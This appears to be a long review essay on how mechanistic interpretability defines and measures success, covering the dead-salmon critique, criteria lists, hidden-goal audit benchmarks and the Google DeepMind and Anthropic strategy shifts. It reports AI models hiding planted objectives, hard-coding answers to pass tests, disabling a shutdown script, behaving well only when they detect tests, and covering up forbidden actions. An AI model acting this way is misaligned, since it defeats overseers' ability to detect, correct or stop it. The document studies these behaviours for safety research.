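In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the task, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many points. An analysis that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm at each point will flag about 50 out of 1,000 points where nothing is happening.

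Méloux and colleagues, who had found many explanations for one small XOR network, drew the comparison with interpretability in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. The correction would not help when a result is well above chance but no better than the result on a random network, which can happen with probes.

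They proposed treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the chosen measure of error. If the questions ask for the results of interchange interventions, and D is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, then interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e). Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness fit the scheme too, with different questions and different measures of error.

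Researchers would also report how much the answer varies with the data, random seed and settings, and compare the answer with explicit alternatives. They could run the same analysis on networks with random weights, networks with only some layers reset, or copies saved partway through training. If the trained network gives a stronger result than each of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

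Beating a random network is a weak criterion, because several incompatible explanations might all meet it. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two causes of this problem. Sometimes the method allows too many kinds of explanation, and the remedy is to allow fewer. In other cases the network has redundant mechanisms, and the researcher needs more varied interventions to tell them apart. Asking fewer questions doesn't help, since every explanation that fitted before will still fit. If the researcher cannot tell the explanations apart from the evidence, they should report all of them.

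Méloux and colleagues accept that the right kind of explanation depends on the purpose, but hold that once someone has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. They add that people who believe in one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out. Preferring simple explanations may not be enough, because two can be equally simple.

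The proposal makes assumptions visible but doesn't stop anyone from choosing questions that favour their own explanation. Reporting every good candidate explanation is also much harder for a language model than for a network small enough to search exhaustively. Repeating the analysis with different data and seeds takes less work, but the method may never find some of the explanations. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

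### The criteria lists of 2026

In May 2026 Lee and colleagues proposed that a claim should be falsifiable, reproducible across runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and able to predict failures before anyone observes them. None of the four types of method they rated met all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
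| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

Concept bottleneck models make their predictions through concepts that experts chose in advance. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the prediction changes, and such corrections significantly improved one model's readings of knee X-rays. But the concepts are hard to transfer to other tasks. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their latents depend on the training data. In one case, a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data did not generalise to web text.

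All 12 ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and five of them are "maybe". Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility, but a probe can reliably find information that the network never uses, so reproducibility alone guarantees little. Lee and colleagues accept that a claim can be falsifiable and reproducible and still be a poor guide to action, as in their translation example, where a neuron might respond to doctors or to men.

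*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, proposes that explanations should be faithful to the model's computation, legible to people, and broad enough to apply to other examples. Meeting only two of these criteria is not enough, because a faithful circuit can be too large to understand and a readable feature may have no effect on the behaviour being explained.

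The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has the most detailed list. Its five dimensions are:

- **attribution faithfulness:** whether a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions
- **completeness:** how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for
- **stability:** whether the findings survive changes of random seed, settings and wording
- **causal validity:** whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
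- **human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people predict the model or fix its errors

Each dimension has suggested formulas. The formula for necessity gives the share of performance lost when someone disables the part. The attention head in the keys example would score 0.75, but the name mover heads in the indirect object circuit would score only about 0.05, because their backup heads take over.

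To measure human interpretability, researchers would compare how well people predict the model's behavior with and without the explanation. If people are right 70% of the time with it and 60% without it, the explanation has improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report all five dimensions, including failures and comparisons with simpler methods. They acknowledge that this could require too many resources for large studies, and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

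### Agreements and conflicts

| Criterion | Proposals that address it | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new cases | Kästner and Crook; Sharkey and colleagues; Ayonrinde and Jaburi; Lee and colleagues; *From Approximation to Emergence* | Lee and colleagues stress predicting failures; the others include successful behaviour too |
| Stability | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Lee and colleagues; Barez and colleagues | The last two want the same finding each time; the first accepts several if researchers report them all |
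| Comparison with alternatives | Sharkey and colleagues; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Barez and colleagues | Competing methods; altered networks; simpler methods and random directions |
| Simplicity or readability | Ayonrinde and Jaburi; *From Approximation to Emergence*; Barez and colleagues | Complexity of the explanation; ease of inspection; tests with people |
| Coverage | Kästner and Crook; Barez and colleagues | The whole system; one behaviour |
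| A single correct explanation | Ayonrinde and Jaburi; Williams and colleagues; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Yes; no; only for a fixed task, and only if the evidence can single it out |

Most of the lists require successful predictions, and nearly all favour evidence from interventions over correlations. The conflict over stability is substantive. If a method finds a different circuit each time, Lee and colleagues would count this against it. Méloux and colleagues would first ask whether the network contains several circuits that work equally well, in which case the variation is informative.

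The lists also give old terms new meanings. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it and the full model behaved alike after the same parts were removed from both. Barez and colleagues use completeness to mean the amount of behaviour explained. Their sufficiency score is close to what Wang and colleagues called faithfulness, while their "attribution faithfulness" concerns the accuracy of importance scores.

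Criteria for faithfulness may disagree even when faithfulness is defined more narrowly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers explanations that assign importance scores to four input features. One criterion compares all four scores with the effect of removing each feature, while two others depend only on which two features rank highest. For every pair of criteria, the paper constructs two explanations of the same output that the criteria rank in opposite orders. These examples show that the criteria can disagree, but not how often they do in practice.

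### Use in research

Some philosophical criticism has changed experiments. After researchers reported that they could read a language model's "beliefs" from its activations, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes they used generalised poorly. They also argued that information counts as a belief only if the model uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and with interventions to test whether the information affects the model's output.

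Early studies of introspection in models checked only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model could give accurate reports without introspecting, by drawing on general knowledge of similar systems. Long and several interpretability researchers then tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Williams and colleagues nevertheless call engagement with philosophy a minority trend among interpretability researchers.

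There is less evidence that researchers use the general lists. Méloux and colleagues partly adopt Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues as part of their own framework. Barez and colleagues cite the virtues and describe such proposals as "largely conceptual". Barez also co-authored the paper by Lee and colleagues, which had proposed a different list six months earlier.

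## Success judged by practical results: hidden-goal audits and the laboratories' change of aims

Sharkey and colleagues thought the most demanding test of an explanation was to use it for a practical goal and match competing methods. In 2025 and 2026 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both turned towards such goals. In an early experiment of this kind, researchers had to find a flaw that their colleagues had trained a language model to hide.

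### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an experiment called an "auditing game". Companies often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Reward models have biases, so an answer can score well without being good. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit these biases wherever it could and not to reveal this objective. For example, it would put chocolate in a recipe because it had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

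Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. Between them, the successful teams tested the model's behaviour, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to see which features were active.

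Two descriptions of the game from April 2025 differ in emphasis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that several teams had succeeded and that some had used interpretability tools productively. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead attributed the success largely to samples of the training data, and noted that the team without those samples failed.

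Both accounts are accurate, but we can't tell from the game how much each kind of access contributed. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure could be due to either. Separating the two effects would take one team with only the weights and another with only the data. In a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also pointed out that a small fraction of the documents the teams received were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search for text with a certain meaning. A company auditing its own model would also have the training data, but if the model had picked up a bad goal by accident, there might be no documents that describe it.

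The same researchers still thought the field had learned something from the game about finding hidden goals. The game also had an advantage over most tests of explanations because its organisers knew the right answer. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

### The audit benchmarks of 2026

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because nobody can play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on invented documents about the behaviour. Many models then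 disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to disclose it, using either of two methods.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the results. Black-box tools work only with a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools use its internals. In the first three rows after "None", a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

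| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automatic auditing program | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

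Without the helper model, the three best tools did no better than plain chat. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. For example, one model was sceptical of laws that regulate AI. On an easy version of this model, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But with each of two of the black-box tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

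In other cases, the SAE produced a good clue but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, yet the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". The benchmark therefore measures how well a particular investigator can use a tool, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation measured how well experts could use explanations. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same SAE.

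An investigator may also credit a tool with information that could have been obtained by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the *Pando* benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as answering yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third learned to explain their real rule when prompted, a third had no training in explaining themselves, and the rest confidently gave a false rule based on unrelated facts. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

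Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output, and let Acc be the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the amount of information that W adds about the model's next decision. If the explanation already settles the decision, I is 0 and no tool can improve on it. The limit is loose otherwise. An I of 0.005 would allow a gain of 5 percentage points, and the outcome of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 in the same units. It also applies to an ideal investigator, whereas a real one may benefit from a tool that only presents known information more clearly.

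When the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting them did at least as well as every white-box method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model directly into scores for words, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts changed the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input. A tool could show that the model had detected low oversight but not whether this affected its answer, a limitation researchers had already found in probes.

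### How researchers plant the behaviour

Success on these benchmarks depends partly on how the test models were made. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave two small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, four white-box methods were much better at revealing the quirk in some models than in others.

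Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of new examples. Szablewski and colleagues also put the behaviour into part of a model's original training data, which is closer to how a real model would acquire an unwanted behaviour. This often made the behaviour harder to find. Behaviours that a model had learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still to find. The usual method may therefore make interpretability tools look better than they are.

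Training can also damage a model in ways that make the tools look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned only to answer yes or no. When asked for a reason, such a model might write nothing. The models' written reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, on a scale where the original model scores 100%. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers largely repaired the damage. The more a model's general abilities improved, the better the logit lens became at recovering its rule. In 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

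Both groups want realistic test models, but Szablewski and colleagues want the behaviour to arise through ordinary training, while Wang, Bau and Wallace want the model to be otherwise normal. A behaviour that arises through ordinary training tends to be harder to audit. Keeping the model otherwise normal seems to make an audit easier, at least with the logit lens, although the evidence is a correlation in small models. It is therefore unclear whether success rates on current benchmarks overstate or understate how well audits would find real hidden goals.

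Wang, Bau and Wallace propose that researchers check whether a test model shows the planted behaviour, whether it has kept its abilities, and whether its text and activations still look natural. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the behaviour, but none had reported all of the other properties. An audit with a known answer avoids the dispute over what makes an explanation faithful, but researchers then have to agree on what makes a good test model.

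### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed to completely reverse engineer neural networks. They now wanted to solve problems that might matter directly for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They called on more researchers who shared this purpose to make the same change.

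The team changed its aims partly out of disappointment. SAEs still left substantial errors that showed no sign of going away, and backup components made ablation results hard to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and act over many steps, which makes their behaviour far harder to trace than the choice of a single word. The team suspected that networks contain some clear structure, which researchers had found, and a long tail of messy rules, on which they had made little progress.

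The team also changed its aims because models had begun to recognise tests, exploit loopholes in their training and sometimes resist being shut down, so researchers could study these problems directly instead of imagining them. The team thought AGI might arrive within two to five years and particularly valued work that would be useful in that time. Its members did not want ambitious reverse engineering to stop, and called it "one bet among several".

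Their new method starts with a goal for future AI systems, which they call a North Star. Since those systems don't exist yet, researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. If the goal is to identify hidden aims in powerful models, the proxy task could be an auditing game. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would convince a researcher that they were closer to the goal. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching phrases such as "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people strategically, so the team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without bringing them closer to the goal.

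Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as usefulness. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its work. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model can also reconsider but fails to do so at the right times. To test this, they let the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

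Olah and colleagues had also asked for falsifiable predictions in 2020, but they would have accepted a prediction about how a neuron responds to a rotated image. The Google DeepMind team wants at least some predictions that don't depend on interpretability's own concepts. The team finds it more convincing to show that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail than to say that an SAE latent seems to represent awareness of being tested.

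### Starting with the simplest method

The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and turning to more complicated ones only if these fail. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told partway through a series of mathematics problems that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

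The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. They saw no need to examine its activations. Changing the prompt tested their hypothesis, because the model might have kept resisting. The result doesn't establish that the same explanation holds for other models, and the researchers noted that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer instruction.

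AuditBench later gave this advice some support, since its best tools were black-box. But reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the relevant parts. In *Pando*, prompting lost its advantage when the models stopped explaining themselves truthfully.

The team's most contested claim was that researchers should judge ambitious work, like all other work, by its results on tasks. It drew this lesson from its own research on SAEs, where better reconstruction scores had not shown what SAEs could be used for. Complicated methods would still be acceptable if they achieved something that simpler ones could not. But partial progress, such as a circuit that explains half of a behaviour, would count for little unless it made a measurable difference on a task. The team also held work on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because these models are so unlike the leading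 ones. That included most of the research on indirect object identification, the task on which the field had developed its tests for circuits.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

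Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition. They took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the model's activations on the two as a steering vector, v. They then subtracted it while the model was answering the test questions:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the normal activation, h′ is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%.

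The result is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but the 8% is hard to interpret. The steering removed only part of the model's awareness, and the Google DeepMind team considered the tests highly contrived. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubted this, but called it an important possibility to check. One check is to steer with unrelated vectors of the same strength and see whether the model misbehaves as often.

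The team concluded from the case that a vector from a single pair of prompts had worked at least as well as SAEs, which the field had worked on for years partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. It also noted that Lindsey's group had needed only a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team even said that this was not interpretability, because the researchers had used the model's internals to control it, not to explain it. Nanda considered the case influential enough to open his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with it the next day.

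Lindsey's group did not follow the procedure that the Google DeepMind team recommends. It began by asking what the model would do if it believed it was in real use, and ran experiments to find out. Lindsey told the team that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and warned against focusing on them too much. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not change its behaviour. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, the rate they measured would have depended as much on their search as on the model.

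### Anthropic's aims in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Amodei had set the far more ambitious goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted researchers to examine a model much as doctors use an MRI scan, to find out whether it tended to lie or seek power, where its safeguards were weak, and what it was good and bad at. After further training, they would examine it again to check whether the problems had gone.

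Amodei based this optimism mainly on recent work with features and circuits. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems within 5 to 10 years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the research was ready.

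In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities substantially over the past year. It had previously focused on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now put more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team would monitor models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words, look for the causes of unwanted behaviour, and study how models think and generalise.

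Lindsey's first reason is that safety work now needs interpretability. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had to work out why, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The other concern is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

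This second concern changes the argument for starting with simple methods. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning. If newer models do more of their thinking without words, researchers will run out of black-box methods sooner, and under the team's rule they would then study the model's internals.

Amodei's goal and the new priorities are both meant to find out what is wrong with a model, but a scan should find problems that nobody suspected. An investigation into an incident starts with a problem that someone has already noticed, so it can succeed while many others remain hidden. White-box monitoring is closer to the scan because it could catch misbehaviour as it happens.

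Published results were still well short of Amodei's goal by the end of 2026. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate with white-box tools was only 46.9% on the easiest models. That benchmark used an older model, a weak investigator and outside researchers' tools, so it may underestimate what Anthropic can do internally. But the agent also had ten guesses and was told that there was a hidden behaviour to find.

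### The case for full understanding

Four days after the Google DeepMind team's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that reports of the death of ambitious interpretability were "greatly exaggerated", because researchers had been finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits. Gao's own recent work trained models with most of their weights set to zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain. The Google DeepMind team had already acknowledged some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the leading models.

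Gao mainly argued that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows why this could matter. The researchers used the vector to raise the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to 8%, but how to interpret the new figure depends on what else the vector changed. They could determine that from a full account of how the model recognises tests and chooses its actions.

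One commenter, replying to Gao, doubted that anyone could have such an account, arguing that AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, which is more than one human mind can hold. Lillicrap and Kording had raised the same problem in 2019. The commenter also considered a weaker goal, that a person could answer any particular question about the model given enough time, without having to know everything. This goal is easier to defend and closer to the pragmatic view, since someone then has to decide which questions are worth the time.

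A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected to how the team chose research. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, least of all before they had worked out their theories, and feared that asking researchers to show how every project will have an impact within ten years steers them away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

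The team had anticipated this objection and partly agreed with it. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs, but thought some researchers should continue it. They recommended a limited period of free exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a search for a task that could confirm the findings. Their main reply was that researchers enjoy basic science and so probably do too much of it, though they admitted that they found it hard to tell how many people were really working on full reverse engineering.

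The example of Darwin is also weak evidence, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded. But two weeks is short for a difficult problem, and Lindsey described a project that needed longer. It began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They could state a practical test only after that, which was whether holding the direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate. The Google DeepMind team accepted that its limits might not suit Lindsey's group, which has good judgement about what to explore and early access to new models.

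*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that December by another researcher, argued that both camps had missed something. It held that the pragmatic side was right to base its work on a model's actual behaviour and was closer to solving specific problems, such as explanations that don't match what a model does. So even some critics of the change agreed that interpretability should be judged by evidence from outside its own methods.

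Potts defended interpretability against a different complaint, that it had contributed nothing to AI progress. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several improvements that came from studying networks' internals. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising a network to design a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer, and research on causal abstraction improved steering. These examples support curiosity-driven research, since they are good evidence that understanding networks can bring benefits nobody planned, but they are weaker evidence of benefits to safety because a more capable image classifier is not necessarily safer.

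Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubted the whole programme. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, and thought its disappointing results had been easy to foresee. He partly blamed the community's excessive deference to Olah. The Google DeepMind team's account supports the criticism of full reverse engineering, but the steering of Sonnet 4.5 shows that studying a model's internals can be useful for safety.

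### One purpose and several measures

By December 2026 both laboratories wanted interpretability to help with the safety of current and near-future models, and neither treated a complete account of a network as the main aim. Some researchers had also contributed to work at both. Lindsey had commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind announcement, and Arthur Conmy, one of its authors, later worked on AuditBench at Anthropic.

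They had not agreed on how to measure success. The Google DeepMind team asked researchers to name a task, compare their method with simpler ones and drop the project if they couldn't find a task to confirm its findings. Lindsey preferred to explore first. The Google DeepMind team described his evidence that steering Sonnet 4.5 had worked as a "you know it when you see it" kind of result. Doshi-Velez and Kim had complained in 2017 that researchers judged interpretability this way.

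Real incidents make a common measure difficult. When Anthropic investigates why Claude attacked a computer system, it has no known correct answer to check its explanation against. Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved if it had never suspected a test. Model organisms provide a known answer, but the success rate depends on how researchers train them. Laboratories that adopted proxy tasks could still choose different ones, and researchers can't compare a success rate from an auditing game with a rise in misbehaviour after steering.

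## What kind of agreement the field has: boundary objects and standards

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the same models, enter the same competitions and go to the same workshops, yet they define "circuit", "feature" and "faithfulness" differently. Sociologists of science have found this combination of shared work and differing definitions in successful projects. They explain it partly by boundary objects, which several groups use but each understands in its own way, and partly by standards, which get people to do or name things the same way.

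### The museum at Berkeley

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, to learn how people with little in common could produce reliable science together. They concluded that cooperation doesn't require consensus.

Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, was developing a theory of how changing environments drive natural selection, and needed detailed records of which animals lived where over many years. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a sugar and shipping fortune, had founded and funded the museum. She wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared, and took little interest in Grinnell's theory. Amateur collectors liked camping and outwitting animals, and hoped to contribute to serious research. The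 university wanted money and prestige. Trappers wanted cash. Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to stop them from breaking animals' skulls by hitting them on the head.

Grinnell made the collectors' and biologists' work fit together partly by standardizing methods. Collectors had to note the place, time and habitat of each capture in a fixed format. They could learn these rules without knowing any evolutionary theory, and the biologists could then analyse what they sent in. The rules also had to be simple enough for people already busy catching animals in the wilderness. Star and Griesemer stress that Grinnell standardized how people worked and not why, so differences over evolution didn't disrupt the work.

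But shared methods were not enough. The groups also needed things that each could use for its own purposes, which Star and Griesemer call boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. Its definition is loose in common use and becomes tighter when one group works with it alone. They found four types at the museum:

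- **repositories**, such as the collection itself, from which each group can take what it needs
- **ideal types**, such as the concept of a species, which describes no single specimen exactly
- **coincident boundaries**, where the outline is the same but the contents differ: collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones
- **standardized forms**, such as the one collectors filled in for each animal

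Interpretability has counterparts to several of these. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that laboratories released are a repository, used by both the designers of new SAEs and their critics. Indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name, is rather like the map of California. Wang and colleagues filled it in with 26 attention heads, Miller and colleagues with connections between components, and Sutter and colleagues with an algorithm that records the order of the names. Activation patching resembles Grinnell's field rules, since people can patch a model in the same way while disagreeing about what an explanation is, but they have been much less strict than Grinnell about the details.

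The museum is a single, successful case. Star and Griesemer call their account suggestive rather than conclusive, and they had fuller records of Grinnell and Alexander than of the collectors and trappers. Reconciling the different meanings took a great deal of work, and they thought that simply letting every group do as it liked could not have replaced it.

### The part that later users dropped

The original concept of a boundary object had three components: people interpret the object differently, the groups' information needs and ways of working give it its structure, and people move back and forth between a loose common form and more tailored ones. After the concept became popular, Star (2010) complained in *This is Not a Boundary Object* that much later work had concentrated on differing interpretations and had often confused them with the movement between forms.

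The museum example shows why they are not the same. Grinnell's biologists used collectors' specimens and field notes to list the species in each place, then used those lists to map ecological zones. They also kept the common form familiar enough for the collectors to continue supplying specimens. If the collectors and biologists had simply meant different things by "species", the biologists would have learned nothing from the specimens.

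Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* recounts another of Star's examples. The concept of a boundary object is more useful for studying the networks of people whose work is connected through the flag than for observing that people see different things in it. Star did not find that observation very interesting by itself.

These ideas suggest four questions about a term or method in interpretability. Do groups with different aims rely on it? Can they interpret it differently? Does it have a precise form that at least one group uses? And do people move between the loose and precise forms, for example by checking whether a score still captures the general idea?

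### The seven cases

The table applies the four questions to one item from each case. The answers are judgements, and others might answer some differently.

| Case | Item | Shared in people's work? | Flexible? | Precise local form? | Movement between the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and saliency maps | "faithfulness" | yes | yes | yes, many | some |
| The name of the field | "mechanistic" | mainly as a label | yes | yes, but few use it | little |
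| Tests for a circuit | "circuit" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Formal tests | causal abstraction | by some groups | little | yes | little |
| SAEs and neurons | "feature" | yes | yes | yes, as latents or neurons | some |
| General criteria | "good explanation" | little | yes | in some lists | little |
| Practical results | hidden-goal audit | yes | yes | yes | some |

"Circuit" is the best example of a boundary object. In general use it means a part of the network that carries out some behaviour, but each group defines it more precisely in its own way. The groups then compare their definitions with the general idea and with one another. Miller and colleagues noticed that Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of whole heads. Shi and colleagues turned the criteria for a circuit into statistical tests and ran them on circuits others had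 published. As at the museum, much of the cooperation depended on sharing an object as well as a word, since researchers who defined circuits differently could still examine the same 26 heads in GPT-2 small.

Nearly everyone accepts the broad idea of "faithfulness", that an explanation should match what the model actually computes. Researchers turn this idea into a score, such as the share of a logit difference that a circuit preserves, and then report the score as "faithfulness". Fewer go back to ask whether the score still measures that match, as Ameisen and colleagues did for attribution graphs and Mueller and colleagues did for circuits.

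The history of "feature" shows how a precise meaning can displace a loose one. Researchers who called an SAE's outputs "features" made each one a feature of the network by definition, while those who called them "latents" could still ask whether a given latent was a feature.

"Mechanistic" fits the concept least well of the four. It has precise definitions, such as Geiger and colleagues' requirement of a complete causal path from input to output, but few people use them. Researchers gather under the word at the same workshops, where they can exchange results about circuits, probes or audits without deciding what it means. This helps them, but the word serves as a sign of membership. The forum post that explained its old and new meanings to newcomers is one of the few attempts to translate between them.

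Causal abstraction was precise from the start, so researchers either use the method or don't. They haven't settled which mappings to allow, but once a group has chosen, the test is exact. People wrote the general lists of criteria for the whole field, but few researchers have built their work around them. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* suggests that boundary objects can be difficult to design partly because people concentrate on the object rather than on the processes that produce it. The museum's boundary objects arose from the work itself, without any one person or group planning them.

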